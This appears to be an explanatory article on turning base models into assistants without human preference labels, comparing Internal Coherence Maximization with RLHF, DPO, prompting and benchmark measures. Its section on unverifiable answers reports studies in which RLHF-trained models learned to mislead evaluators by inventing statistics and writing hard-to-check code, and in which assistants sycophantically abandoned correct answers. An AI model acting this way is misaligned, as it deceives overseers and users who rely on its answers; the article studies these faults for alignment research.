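# Training a helpful assistant from a base model without human preference labels, and how it compares with human-supervised training

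## What turns a base model into an assistant, and where do people come in?

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This first stage of training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been further trained to follow instructions. An assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a model that has been further trained to answer users' requests helpfully, honestly and without causing harm.

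Developers usually rely on human judgement to turn a base model into an assistant. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and each mark is a human preference label. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 2 chat models used nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million items of preference feedback. The same paper, from a team working mostly at Anthropic, describes an attempt to train an assistant without any human preference labels. Judging such attempts requires knowing what the labels do in ordinary training and where else people contribute.

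A simple prompt shows the difference between a base model and an assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, continues with George W. Bush, then adds who governed Florida that year and which Arizona senator later lost to Obama, and runs on into fragments about an executive order, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B is an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI made by applying its own training recipe to Llama 3.1. It responds to the prompt as a question, saying in two sentences that Bush was the president and that he served from January 20, 2001, to January 20, 2009, and then stops.

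The gap is wider when the prompt is an instruction instead of a half-finished sentence. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. The researchers asked both models, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. InstructGPT wrote the story. GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments, one of them about a child with an imaginary friend, which is a sensible continuation because writing assignments on the web often appear in lists. The researchers chose the prompts to illustrate this difference, but they did not select among the outputs. They also report that on another of these prompts, a question about a piece of code, GPT-3 did give an answer about half the time, so the base model had the ability to answer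 but did so unreliably.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) generalizes from this, describing the training as a way to "unlock" capabilities that GPT-3 already had. Its reason is that the training used less than 2% of the computation and data of pre-training. Lambert holds a similar view but now restricts it to light training recipes, because the share of computation that developers use after pre-training has grown quickly. Methods without human labels depend heavily on whether this view is correct, because if labels mostly bring out what a base model has already learned, something else might bring it out too.

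### The conventional route

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and later work follows the version used for InstructGPT. That version begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but every training text is now a request followed by a good answer. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write the answers. The contractors also had to write more than 11,000 of the roughly 13,000 training prompts, because customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions.

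Example answers are expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or safety there is rarely one correct answer to imitate. In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. This is why a second kind of data, preference pairs, is used. In an example the survey takes from a public dataset called PRISM, someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers only "Jacob Zuma", while the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the reader to check a recent source. The person preferred the longer answer. The label records that choice but not the reason for it, which may have been accuracy, courtesy or length.

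OpenAI collected such comparisons by asking its labellers to rank between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which puts a rough limit on how well any model could predict an individual choice.

From these pairs developers train a reward model, which gives an answer a score. It is usually a language model with its last layer removed, the layer that picks the next token, and an output of a single number in its place. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects the scores to the labels. It holds that the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

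P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over many thousands of pairs. Adding 100 to both scores would change nothing, because the formula uses just the difference, so a score has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero. They also found that reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose choices they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of people who supplied none of the training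 data with 69.6% accuracy.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, now called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm, in OpenAI's case proximal policy optimization (PPO), then changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 customer prompts at this stage and no new human labels, because the reward model scored the answers in place of the labellers.

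A reward model is only an approximation of what people like, and a policy that chases its score too hard can end up producing text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The policy learns to maximize the average of

score of the answer − β × log(probability of the answer under the policy / its probability under the starting model)

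If training has made an answer ten times as likely as it was before, the penalty on that answer is 2.3 times β. The average of the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to its starting point and the less freely it can change to raise its score.

In OpenAI's tests, labellers liked plain GPT-3 least. GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt did better, supervised fine-tuning did better again, and InstructGPT, trained with the full recipe, did best. At the largest model size, labellers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with a prompt full of worked examples in 71%. A separate group of labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests that the labellers weren't simply rewarding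 a model trained on their own taste. A good prompt therefore closes part of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and training on example answers closes more, but a method without human preference labels has to find another way to close the rest.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains the policy directly on preference pairs, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one while limiting change from a fixed reference model. This simplifies training and reduces computation, but it doesn't reduce the need for labels, because every training prompt still needs a preferred and a rejected answer (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*).

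Training recipes have changed a good deal since 2022. By Lambert's account, Tülu 3 is trained first on about a million example answers, most of them generated by other models such as GPT-4o, then on about a million preference pairs, and finally with a short round of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, relies far more on checkable problems, but its last stage uses preference reward models again for general requests, where no program can tell a good answer from a poor one. People now write a much smaller share of the training text, but their earlier judgements still influence new models through the older models that generated the data.

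### Where people enter

Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as aligned to much more than the preferences of the people who ranked its outputs. Going by their account, human input can enter the making of an assistant at five points.

1. People write the prompts, and so decide which tasks the model practises. OpenAI took its prompts from contractors and from customers who had come off a waiting list, and the first names on that list were OpenAI employees.
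2. People state the task or the principles. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelling instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. These instructions leave traces. The team had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, and suspects that this is partly why InstructGPT hedges on easy questions, such as what happens to a pumpkin when a cannonball hits it.
3. People write example answers, either for supervised fine-tuning or as worked examples inside a prompt.
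4. People label preferences. OpenAI's labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and to save money the company had most comparisons labelled by one person only.
5. People check the result. They compare finished models, pick which version to keep and decide whether the behaviour is what they intended.

The places where people come in are not fully separate in practice. OpenAI chose its final supervised model using the reward model's scores, so preference labels influenced the supervised stage even though it is supposed to come before them.

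### Three claims that sound alike

In a paper, training "without human feedback" can mean any of three quite different things, so it helps to check which of the five places had no people involved.

Wen and colleagues used no human preference labels to train their assistant. Instead, a base model of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of answers by itself, using Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), an algorithm that searches for labels that predict one another and do not contradict one another. Their introduction describes the assistant as trained "without any human supervision". Supervision has to mean labels here, because people chose the data and wrote the sentence that defines the task, which is that output A is more helpful, harmless and honest than output B. They also wrote the rule that A cannot beat B while B beats A.

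Saying that the labels came from an AI model is a different claim if that model itself learned from human labels. In much work on AI feedback, a prompted model supplies the preference labels or scores in place of a person. If GPT-4o marks the better answer in each pair, nobody labels anything for that run, but GPT-4o was trained extensively on human labels, and its judgments reflect them. When Wen and colleagues compare ICM with labels from GPT-4o, they therefore count GPT-4o as having access to outside supervision. Such an experiment can show that AI labels are cheaper than human ones, or just as useful, but not that human preference labels are unnecessary, because the judge was trained on them. This is different if the judge is a base model, which has never been trained on preference labels, so interpreting any AI-feedback result requires knowing which kind of judge it used.

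Every method covered here relies on some human input. The base model learned from text that people wrote, including a great deal of advice, argument and complaint about what makes an answer good. Someone also has to name the task, because answer pairs alone don't show that they should be sorted by helpfulness rather than length or politeness. Wen and colleagues write that, in practice, people using their method would still have to specify the principles an assistant should follow and then check that the model interprets them as intended.

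People are involved even when a base model is only prompted, with no further training, because they write the prompt. For the prompted version of GPT-3 in OpenAI's comparison, two of the researchers competed to find the best opening text, spending an hour each. The winning text was the one that led GPT-3 to the highest score from the reward model, which was trained on human preference labels. The choice of prompt therefore depended on those labels, although the prompted model was never trained on them.

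The table compares four approaches at each of the five places. The only one not yet described is Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers by a written list of principles.

| Approach | What people still supply | Source of the preference labels | Which claim fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | Prompts, a one-sentence task description, a consistency rule, checks | The base model itself | No human preference labels in this training run |
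| Constitutional AI | Prompts, the written principles, checks on how the model interprets them | A model that applies the principles | Depends on whether that model learned from human labels |
| AI feedback from a commercial model | Prompts, instructions for the judge, checks | An assistant such as GPT-4o | Labels from an AI that itself learned from human labels |
| Prompting alone | The prompt, often with example answers in it, and checks | None, as there is no further training | No human preference labels, unless they helped to choose the prompt |

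## Why try to do without human preference labels?

Researchers give three reasons for training without human preference labels, even though RLHF used such labels to make InstructGPT far more useful than GPT-3. They argue that people approve wrong answers when they cannot check them, that labels are expensive and labellers disagree, and that a base model may already have learned what a helpful answer looks like. The first concern matters most for future models because it grows as tasks get harder.

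### People approve wrong answers they cannot check

A labeller who can't tell whether an answer is correct has to go by whether it looks correct, so reinforcement learning rewards answers for looking correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in ordinary RLHF, where nobody is trying to produce a deceptive model.

The researchers used two tasks with known correct answers, so they could compare what people believed with what was true. In the first, a small Llama 2 model had to pick one of two answers and argue for it, using questions from QuALITY about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. In the second, a small coding model wrote Python programs to solve problems from APPS, which supplies 34 tests per problem on average. Each model learned first from example answers and then through reinforcement learning with PPO.

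For question answering, the researchers used one of two reward models. One was trained on evaluations of similar arguments by people who had no time limit. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two models. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the collection.

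They then hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork and gave them three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

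| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from evaluations of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

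Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. In the run with the reward from similar arguments, evaluators ended up doing worse than random guessing. The question-answering model had learned to invent statistics and to argue consistently for the wrong choice, whereas the earlier version sometimes started by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. The coding model wrote tangled programs that were hard to read, so evaluators relied on their own few tests, which the programs tended to pass. Evaluators made more mistakes on the later programs even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540), so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

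As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which shows that the problem was the reward and not reinforcement learning itself. But the reward for programs used only two tests and no human labels. The experiment is therefore evidence against any reward that tracks appearance better than truth. A reward model built from a base model's own labels could have the same fault, though Wen and colleagues didn't test one.

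People can also judge these questions well if they have time, since the correct answers in QuALITY come from groups of three to five readers who had no time limit. The paper ends by asking for better help for evaluators. More time for labellers isn't a complete fix, though, because the reward model in the first row also learned from people who had no time limit. Jiaxin Wen, the paper's first author, went on to lead the work on ICM, which instead replaces human labellers and cites these results as a reason.

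### Agreeable answers

A related problem is sycophancy, or seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, typically by agreeing at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

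To find out whether human labels encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 labelled pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. A feature counted as +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if B did and 0 if neither did. They then fitted a weight to each feature:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(sum of weight × feature)

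This simple formula predicted 71.3% of labels it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a response's probability of being preferred by more than about 6%, so the labels favour agreement only mildly, and they also favour truthfulness.

A second experiment tested agreement with the user directly against truth. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each, they generated 4,096 answers that agreed with the user and kept the one a reward model scored as most convincing. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored this answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeable answer, but on the hardest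 misconceptions it still scored the agreeable answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers, five to a pair and without internet access, also tended to pick the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so they picked agreeable answers because they could not always tell which answer was true, not because they were flattered.

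Human labels are only part of the cause of sycophancy. Claude 2's reward model had also learned from AI judgements, and Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy before reinforcement learning started. Reinforcement learning then increased some kinds of sycophancy, while picking the highest-scoring of several answers reduced others. When they added a user request for truthful answers to each conversation, the reward model selected less sycophantic answers without any new labels. This is mildly encouraging for methods that use written instructions in place of labels.

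*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 openly available models from five families at every stage from base model to release. Base models seldom dropped an answer when the user objected, whereas every model with further training did. When the objection named an alternative, most of these further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. This suggests that sycophancy comes from turning base models into assistants. It doesn't show that preference labels are the cause, because the further training also includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and a method that keeps those examples might also produce sycophancy.

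Researchers disagree about what such tests measure. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) count five definitions of sycophancy in use and object that none of this research examines how people perceive the answers. It is also sometimes reasonable for a model to change its answer when a user objects, so counting reversals can overstate sycophancy. These criticisms apply less to the misconception experiment, in which people chose between a true answer and a false but agreeable one.

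### Expensive labels, inconsistent labellers

Careful judgements of hard answers cost more than quick ones. In the 2024 experiments, an evaluator earned $9 for a correct and fully confident verdict on one program. Even so, two evaluators' verdicts on programs correlated at only 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Labellers can also miss differences between models. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early Anthropic paper, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) collected about 6,000 comparisons between models of different sizes. People's preference for larger models rose steadily up to 13 billion parameters but hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. The researchers did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable, and blamed the result on the contractors' brief instructions and their incentive to finish quickly.

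Paying for more labels can average out random disagreement among labellers, but it can't remove errors they share. Suppose each labeller independently picks the better answer 70% of the time. A majority of five then picks it 84% of the time, and a reward model trained on many single labels benefits from a similar kind of averaging. But if the answers are so misleading that each labeller is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right just 32% of the time, so asking more people makes the result worse.

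Cost alone is also a reason to use fewer human labels, but not necessarily to use none. Askell and colleagues first trained reward models on judgements that people had already left on the web, such as votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit and reverts of vandalism on Wikipedia. These models then learned more from the same number of purchased labels than models without this training, even with only 500 pairs. Someone who wants to save money can do this or use AI judges, so the errors that people share remain the stronger reason to avoid human labels altogether.

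### What a base model may already know

A concept of helpfulness can be drawn out of a base model only if the model already has one. Askell and colleagues provided early evidence that it does. Two of them wrote 14 imaginary conversations between a person and a polite, accurate assistant, totaling about 4,600 words, and put them before whatever a user typed. They didn't refine the text against any test.

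The team also wrote about 200 pairs of answers in which one was more helpful, honest or harmless, and checked which answer each model favoured. Long answers are less probable than short ones whatever their quality, so they scored an answer by how much the question raised its probability:

log(probability of the answer given the question / probability of the answer alone)

The prompt raised accuracy, and larger models gained more from it. It helped on the harmlessness pairs too, although none of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. The models seem to have inferred a type of character from the examples, including behaviour the examples didn't show.

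A prompt takes up space and computation every time someone uses the model, so the researchers trained its effect into the weights, a procedure they named context distillation. With C for the conversations and X for other text, they minimized

KL(original model's predictions for X given C, new model's predictions for X without C)

The new model learns to predict text as if the conversations were still in its prompt. Fine-tuning on the conversations themselves has a different effect. For example, a model prompted with the numbers 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, whereas a model fine-tuned on that list learns that such lists are common but doesn't start its next text at 64. Contractors preferred the prompted model to the distilled one only about 53% of the time. So by 2021 researchers could already train an assistant from a base model without preference labels, although people had written the conversations.

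One gap in these results is that the head-to-head tests included no unprompted model, because it would not have kept to a dialogue format. The researchers also warned that a prompted model might imitate honesty without being honest about itself, for instance by implying that it can book a flight.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the same knowledge by having a tuned model answer questions and checking how highly the base model ranked each token of the answer, given the question and the tokens before it. With the smallest Llama 2 base and tuned models, across 1,000 prompts, the base model ranked the tuned model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The lower-ranked tokens were mostly words like "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and they appeared more often near the beginning of an answer. Facts were mostly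 tokens that the base model would have chosen too. The researchers concluded that tuning mainly teaches the style of an assistant.

These percentages can understate how much tuning changes an answer. At each position, the base model is given the tuned model's answer so far, which has already set the direction. In an answer of 250 tokens, a 7% share of changed tokens is about 17, and one of them can turn an explanation into a refusal. Lin and colleagues count refusals and safety warnings as changes in style, but whether the assistant refuses matters a great deal to a user.

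They then tested a prompt named URIAL, which contains general instructions and three example answers, about 1,000 tokens in total. One example is about renewable energy, and another responds to a request for ways to torture a friend who stole money. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the models' answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. URIAL raised the smallest Llama 2 base model's score from 2.90 to 4.33, not far below the 4.47 of Meta's chat version. Two stronger base models using URIAL scored slightly higher than their official tuned versions.

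URIAL needs no preference labels for training, but it still depends on them indirectly. Lin and colleagues adapted its general instructions from Llama 2's chat model and styled its examples after the lists and friendly summaries typical of ChatGPT, a style they suspected came from human feedback. The AI judges were also trained with human feedback. Their scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because RLHF models were rating answers written in the style of other RLHF models, although human comparisons agreed with the AI judges 87.8% of the time.

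*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, a standard test in which each opening question has a follow-up and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. The tuned model had the higher average in all nine pairs. The table shows five of these pairs, with URIAL's score first and the tuned model's second.

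| Base model | Lin and colleagues' test (1–5) | MT-Bench, opening question | MT-Bench, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.33, 4.47 | 5.75, 7.14 | 3.91, 5.91 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 4.63, 4.44 | 7.49, 7.31 | 5.86, 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.74, 4.67 | 7.61, 7.37 | 6.61, 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | not tested | 7.71, 8.96 | 5.09, 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | not tested | 7.96, 8.96 | 5.04, 9.03 |

URIAL wins on opening questions only for the two models on which it had won before. It does badly on follow-ups, partly because its examples are all single exchanges. Adding a second exchange to each example raised the follow-up score of Llama 3.1 8B from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned version's 7.73. URIAL's original success also came partly from its settings for generating text, which always select the most probable token and discourage repetition. With those settings, one Mistral base model scored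 6.61 without examples and 7.00 with them.

So prompting is not enough, but this doesn't show that preference labels are needed, because the tuned models had also learned from many example answers. When Zhao and colleagues used the same high-quality examples for prompting and fine-tuning, the two methods did almost equally well on opening questions, but fine-tuning did clearly better on follow-ups. That fine-tuning used no preference labels, so at least some of the gap can be closed without them.

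### How superficial is the tuning?

The general claim behind this work is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 after tuning a model on only 1,000 examples. According to this hypothesis, a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and later training mostly teaches it which format to use. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that results like URIAL's don't establish this, because they show only that superficial methods work to some degree.

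Part of the argument comes from vague terms. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a measure of how much information one must add to a model to make it good at a task:

C(task at score s, given the model) = length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least s

The program's length includes any training examples, changed weights or prompt in it. Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the researchers look for short ones that work, which gives an upper limit on the shortest length. For mathematics, translation and instruction following, programs of at most 151 kilobytes could bring out strong performance on some of the tasks. But getting the best performance out of a base model could take megabytes or even gigabytes, and post-training reduced this by several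 orders of magnitude. On this account, the base model already has the abilities, and post-training makes them far easier to reach.

The hypothesis could be right and the base model might still need someone to tell it which of its many abilities to use, because even a small amount of information can be hard to get without labels. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it, which typically uses training data for the task. Human labels don't contain much information either. If each of the 3 million items of feedback behind Llama 2's chat models was only a choice between two answers, it carried at most one bit, so together they carried at most 375 kilobytes.

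There is also evidence that post-training changes more than style. *Represented but misread* (2026) traces these changes by intervening inside models at different stages of training. Post-training altered weights in the early layers and how the question draws on the text the model has read, which affected the quality of the model's judgements. The paper finds the hypothesis accurate for how a model represents text but not for the model as a whole. This is a mixed result for label-free training, because the base model may already have the necessary representations, but its ability to use them well still depends on later training.

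### The case for keeping the labels

A base model learns from what people have written, including their mistakes. Askell and colleagues found that without a prompt, larger models produced more toxic text, even in response to harmless openings. With the prompt, larger models produced less. They saw a similar pattern on TruthfulQA, which uses common misconceptions to make larger models do worse. The distilled prompt improved the largest models' results on that test. Some guidance from people can thus overcome part of what pre-training teaches, but a model that labels its own data may still treat a popular error as the truth. Doing without human labellers removes their errors but not those learned from the pre-training text, which is a much larger source of human error.

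Other preferences have no correct answer. Askell and colleagues note that what counts as harmful varies between people and cultures, and with who is using an assistant and when. They conclude that whoever deploys an assistant must take responsibility for how it defines good behaviour. A base model is trained on text from many sides of such disputes, and nobody chooses which side its labels favour. Human labels don't settle these disputes fairly either, since the outcome depends on whom a company hires, but the company can at least find out who the labellers were and hire others.

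Human labels also give developers some control, because instructions to labellers change how a model behaves. OpenAI told its labellers to reward humility and got a model that hedges too much. A developer who sees such a fault can change the instructions and collect new labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, the blog post that accompanied the first version of the ICM paper, Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives only "limited control" over behaviour and so does not remove the need for human input. Their example is a preference for poems about the sun, which ICM has no way to discover.

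### Principles in place of labels

Wen and colleagues argue that ICM need not mean losing control of powerful models if people still write the principles and check how the model interprets them. For each principle, ICM would label which of two answers follows it better, and those labels would replace the human ones in the usual training. Other models might help the people checking by criticizing answers or splitting a task into smaller parts.

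This is a reasonable response to the worry about contested values, because people can inspect and debate written principles more easily than the habits of 40 contractors. But the experiment offered in support, which trained an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet, used only a one-sentence task description. It did not test whether ICM can apply a longer list of principles, or what it does when two principles conflict.

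The reason for dropping labels was that people approve wrong answers to hard questions, but the people who check the model's reading of a principle have the same weakness. In the 2024 study, evaluators approved between 65% and 70% of the wrong answers that a model gave about long passages after RLHF. Wen and colleagues warned that developers who spot-check a few outputs could be fooled in the same way. If AI assistance makes people reliable enough to check, it should also make them more reliable labellers, which leaves less reason to replace them.

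Doing without preference labels still reduces the number of cases people must judge, and checking a few hundred carefully is much easier than labelling millions. But small samples miss rare faults. If a model misapplies a principle in one answer out of 1,000, people who check 300 random answers will find no example of the fault 74% of the time, even if they never make a mistake.

The proposal also leaves open what to do when a check fails. A developer using human labels can collect more examples of the case that went wrong. The natural step with ICM is to reword the principle, which can help only if the base model already has the intended concept and the new wording elicits it. The paper gives no procedure for when the model keeps misapplying a principle, and the obvious one is to ask people for labels.

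## How is helpfulness measured, and what can a reward model tell us?

Researchers cannot measure helpfulness directly, so they compare assistants trained with and without human labels using three substitutes: how often a reward model picks the better of two answers, how highly a separate reward model scores the answers an assistant writes, and how often a judge prefers one assistant's answers to another's. In the June 2025 version of the ICM paper, Wen and colleagues report the accuracy of their reward models and a win rate between assistants, while their revision reports scores for the assistants' answers. Differences between the two versions' results may therefore come from the measures as well as the models.

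### Picking the better of two answers

Researchers used to test a reward model on human preference labels held back from its training. People disagree so often about which answer is better that accuracy on these older test sets peaks between 60% and 70%. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses 2,985 pairs of answers in which one is better for a reason that someone can verify, such as a bug or a false statement in the other.

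| Category | Pairs | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Written by a strong model, or rated highly on MT-Bench | Written by a weaker model, or rated lower |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction | Often reads well but answers a slightly different instruction |
| Safety | 740 | Refuses a dangerous request, or answers a harmless one that contains an alarming word | Does the opposite |
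| Reasoning | 1,431 | A correct program, or a reference solution to a maths problem | A program with a bug, or a model's wrong solution |

The reward model scores the two answers separately and gets the pair right if the better answer has the higher score, so guessing would get 50% of pairs right. The overall result also includes some of the older human-preference test sets, at half weight. On the first leaderboard, the best open reward model got 96.9% of Chat pairs right but 76.8% of Chat Hard pairs.

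People verified which answer in each pair was better, so a reward model trained without human labels can be scored on this test, but the score still depends on human judgements. Those judgements are easier to defend than the ones in ordinary preference data, because whether a program has a given bug is a matter of fact.

High accuracy on clear-cut pairs does not guarantee agreement with ordinary human preferences. A model trained with DPO can be used to score an answer by how much the training raised that answer's probability. Tülu 2 DPO 70B, an earlier assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, was 97.5% accurate on Chat by this method but 52.8% accurate on the older human-preference sets, which is hardly better than guessing.

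### Does accuracy predict a good assistant?

A developer who trains a reward model mostly cares about the final policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top reward models, a higher RewardBench score was associated with worse results after RLHF. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder test and examined in more detail how benchmark scores relate to results after RLHF.

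The test has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users of AI models. Most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing would score 25% on these. The test covers six domains: factual accuracy, maths, safety, staying on topic, following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", and questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For questions with several good answers, a reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one without strongly favouring one correct answer over another, such as red over green.

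The benchmark's labels for factual accuracy come from two language models that judged each answer separately, and the researchers kept a label only if both agreed. Programs checked whether answers followed precise instructions. For maths, the researchers took a majority vote among sampled answers and then verified every item by hand. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench, and the best of them got only 66.3% on precise instructions. Both benchmarks are still used. For instance, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests language-model judges on them.

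Malik and colleagues first tested whether accuracy matters in practice by using 113 reward models for best-of-n sampling, in which a policy writes several answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one. The policy, Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests. A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it picked.

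Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The researchers trained the same policy with PPO against 17 reward models and averaged its scores over nine tests. The policy averaged 54.1 before this training, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data reached 60.3. Poor reward models led to weak policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark brought the policy to roughly the DPO level, so extra accuracy within that range made little difference.

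Some of the most accurate reward models gave poor results when used for training. When Malik and colleagues trained the Tülu policy with a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, Meta's own assistant, the policy did much worse, even though the reward model and the policy both descend from Llama 3.1 8B Base. Results also fell when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning. The researchers recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than using the model itself. Wen and colleagues had a similar mismatch in their first version, where they used reward models based on Claude 3 Haiku to train Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they describe as an oversight.

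Reward-model accuracy is reasonable evidence of how informative the labels are. If a reward model trained on a base model's own labels picks the better answer as often as one trained on human labels, the two sets of labels were probably about equally informative for these pairs. Accuracy is weaker evidence of how helpful an assistant trained with either reward model would be.

### Scoring the assistant's own answers

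A reward model can also grade a finished assistant. The assistant answers a set of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and researchers compare the average scores. No one needs to know the right answers beforehand, so the method takes little work and is easy to apply to open-ended requests.

In their revision, Wen and colleagues had their two assistants write new answers to the prompts from RewardBench, and a production-grade reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored them. The results are grouped by RewardBench category, but they are not RewardBench accuracies, because the evaluation didn't use the benchmark's own answer pairs or labels. This matters most for the Reasoning prompts. RewardBench accuracy there measures how well a reward model can tell working code from broken code, whereas these scores measure how highly the reward model rated the assistants' code without running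 it.

The scores also have no natural unit. A gain of half a point could be trivial under one reward model and large under another, so researchers often rescale the scores, for example by setting the starting policy's average to zero and the standard deviation to one. Rescaling makes a gain easier to interpret, but it doesn't make the reward model more accurate.

### Win rates and their arithmetic

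AlpacaEval, a benchmark from Stanford, uses a language model to judge answers to 805 instructions, which were chosen to resemble what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early assistant. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each instruction. A judge also based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), AlpacaEval's validation used 20,000 human annotations.

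Like any average over a sample, a win rate has a margin of error. If each comparison is independent and ends in a plain win or loss, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the win rate and n is the number of comparisons. For a win rate of 60%, this gives 4.9 percentage points with 100 comparisons and 1.5 with 1,000. The usual 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70% in the smaller test, so the two assistants might be almost equal. In the larger test it runs from 57% to 63%. Asking the judge about more prompts narrows the interval but cannot correct a bias in the judge.

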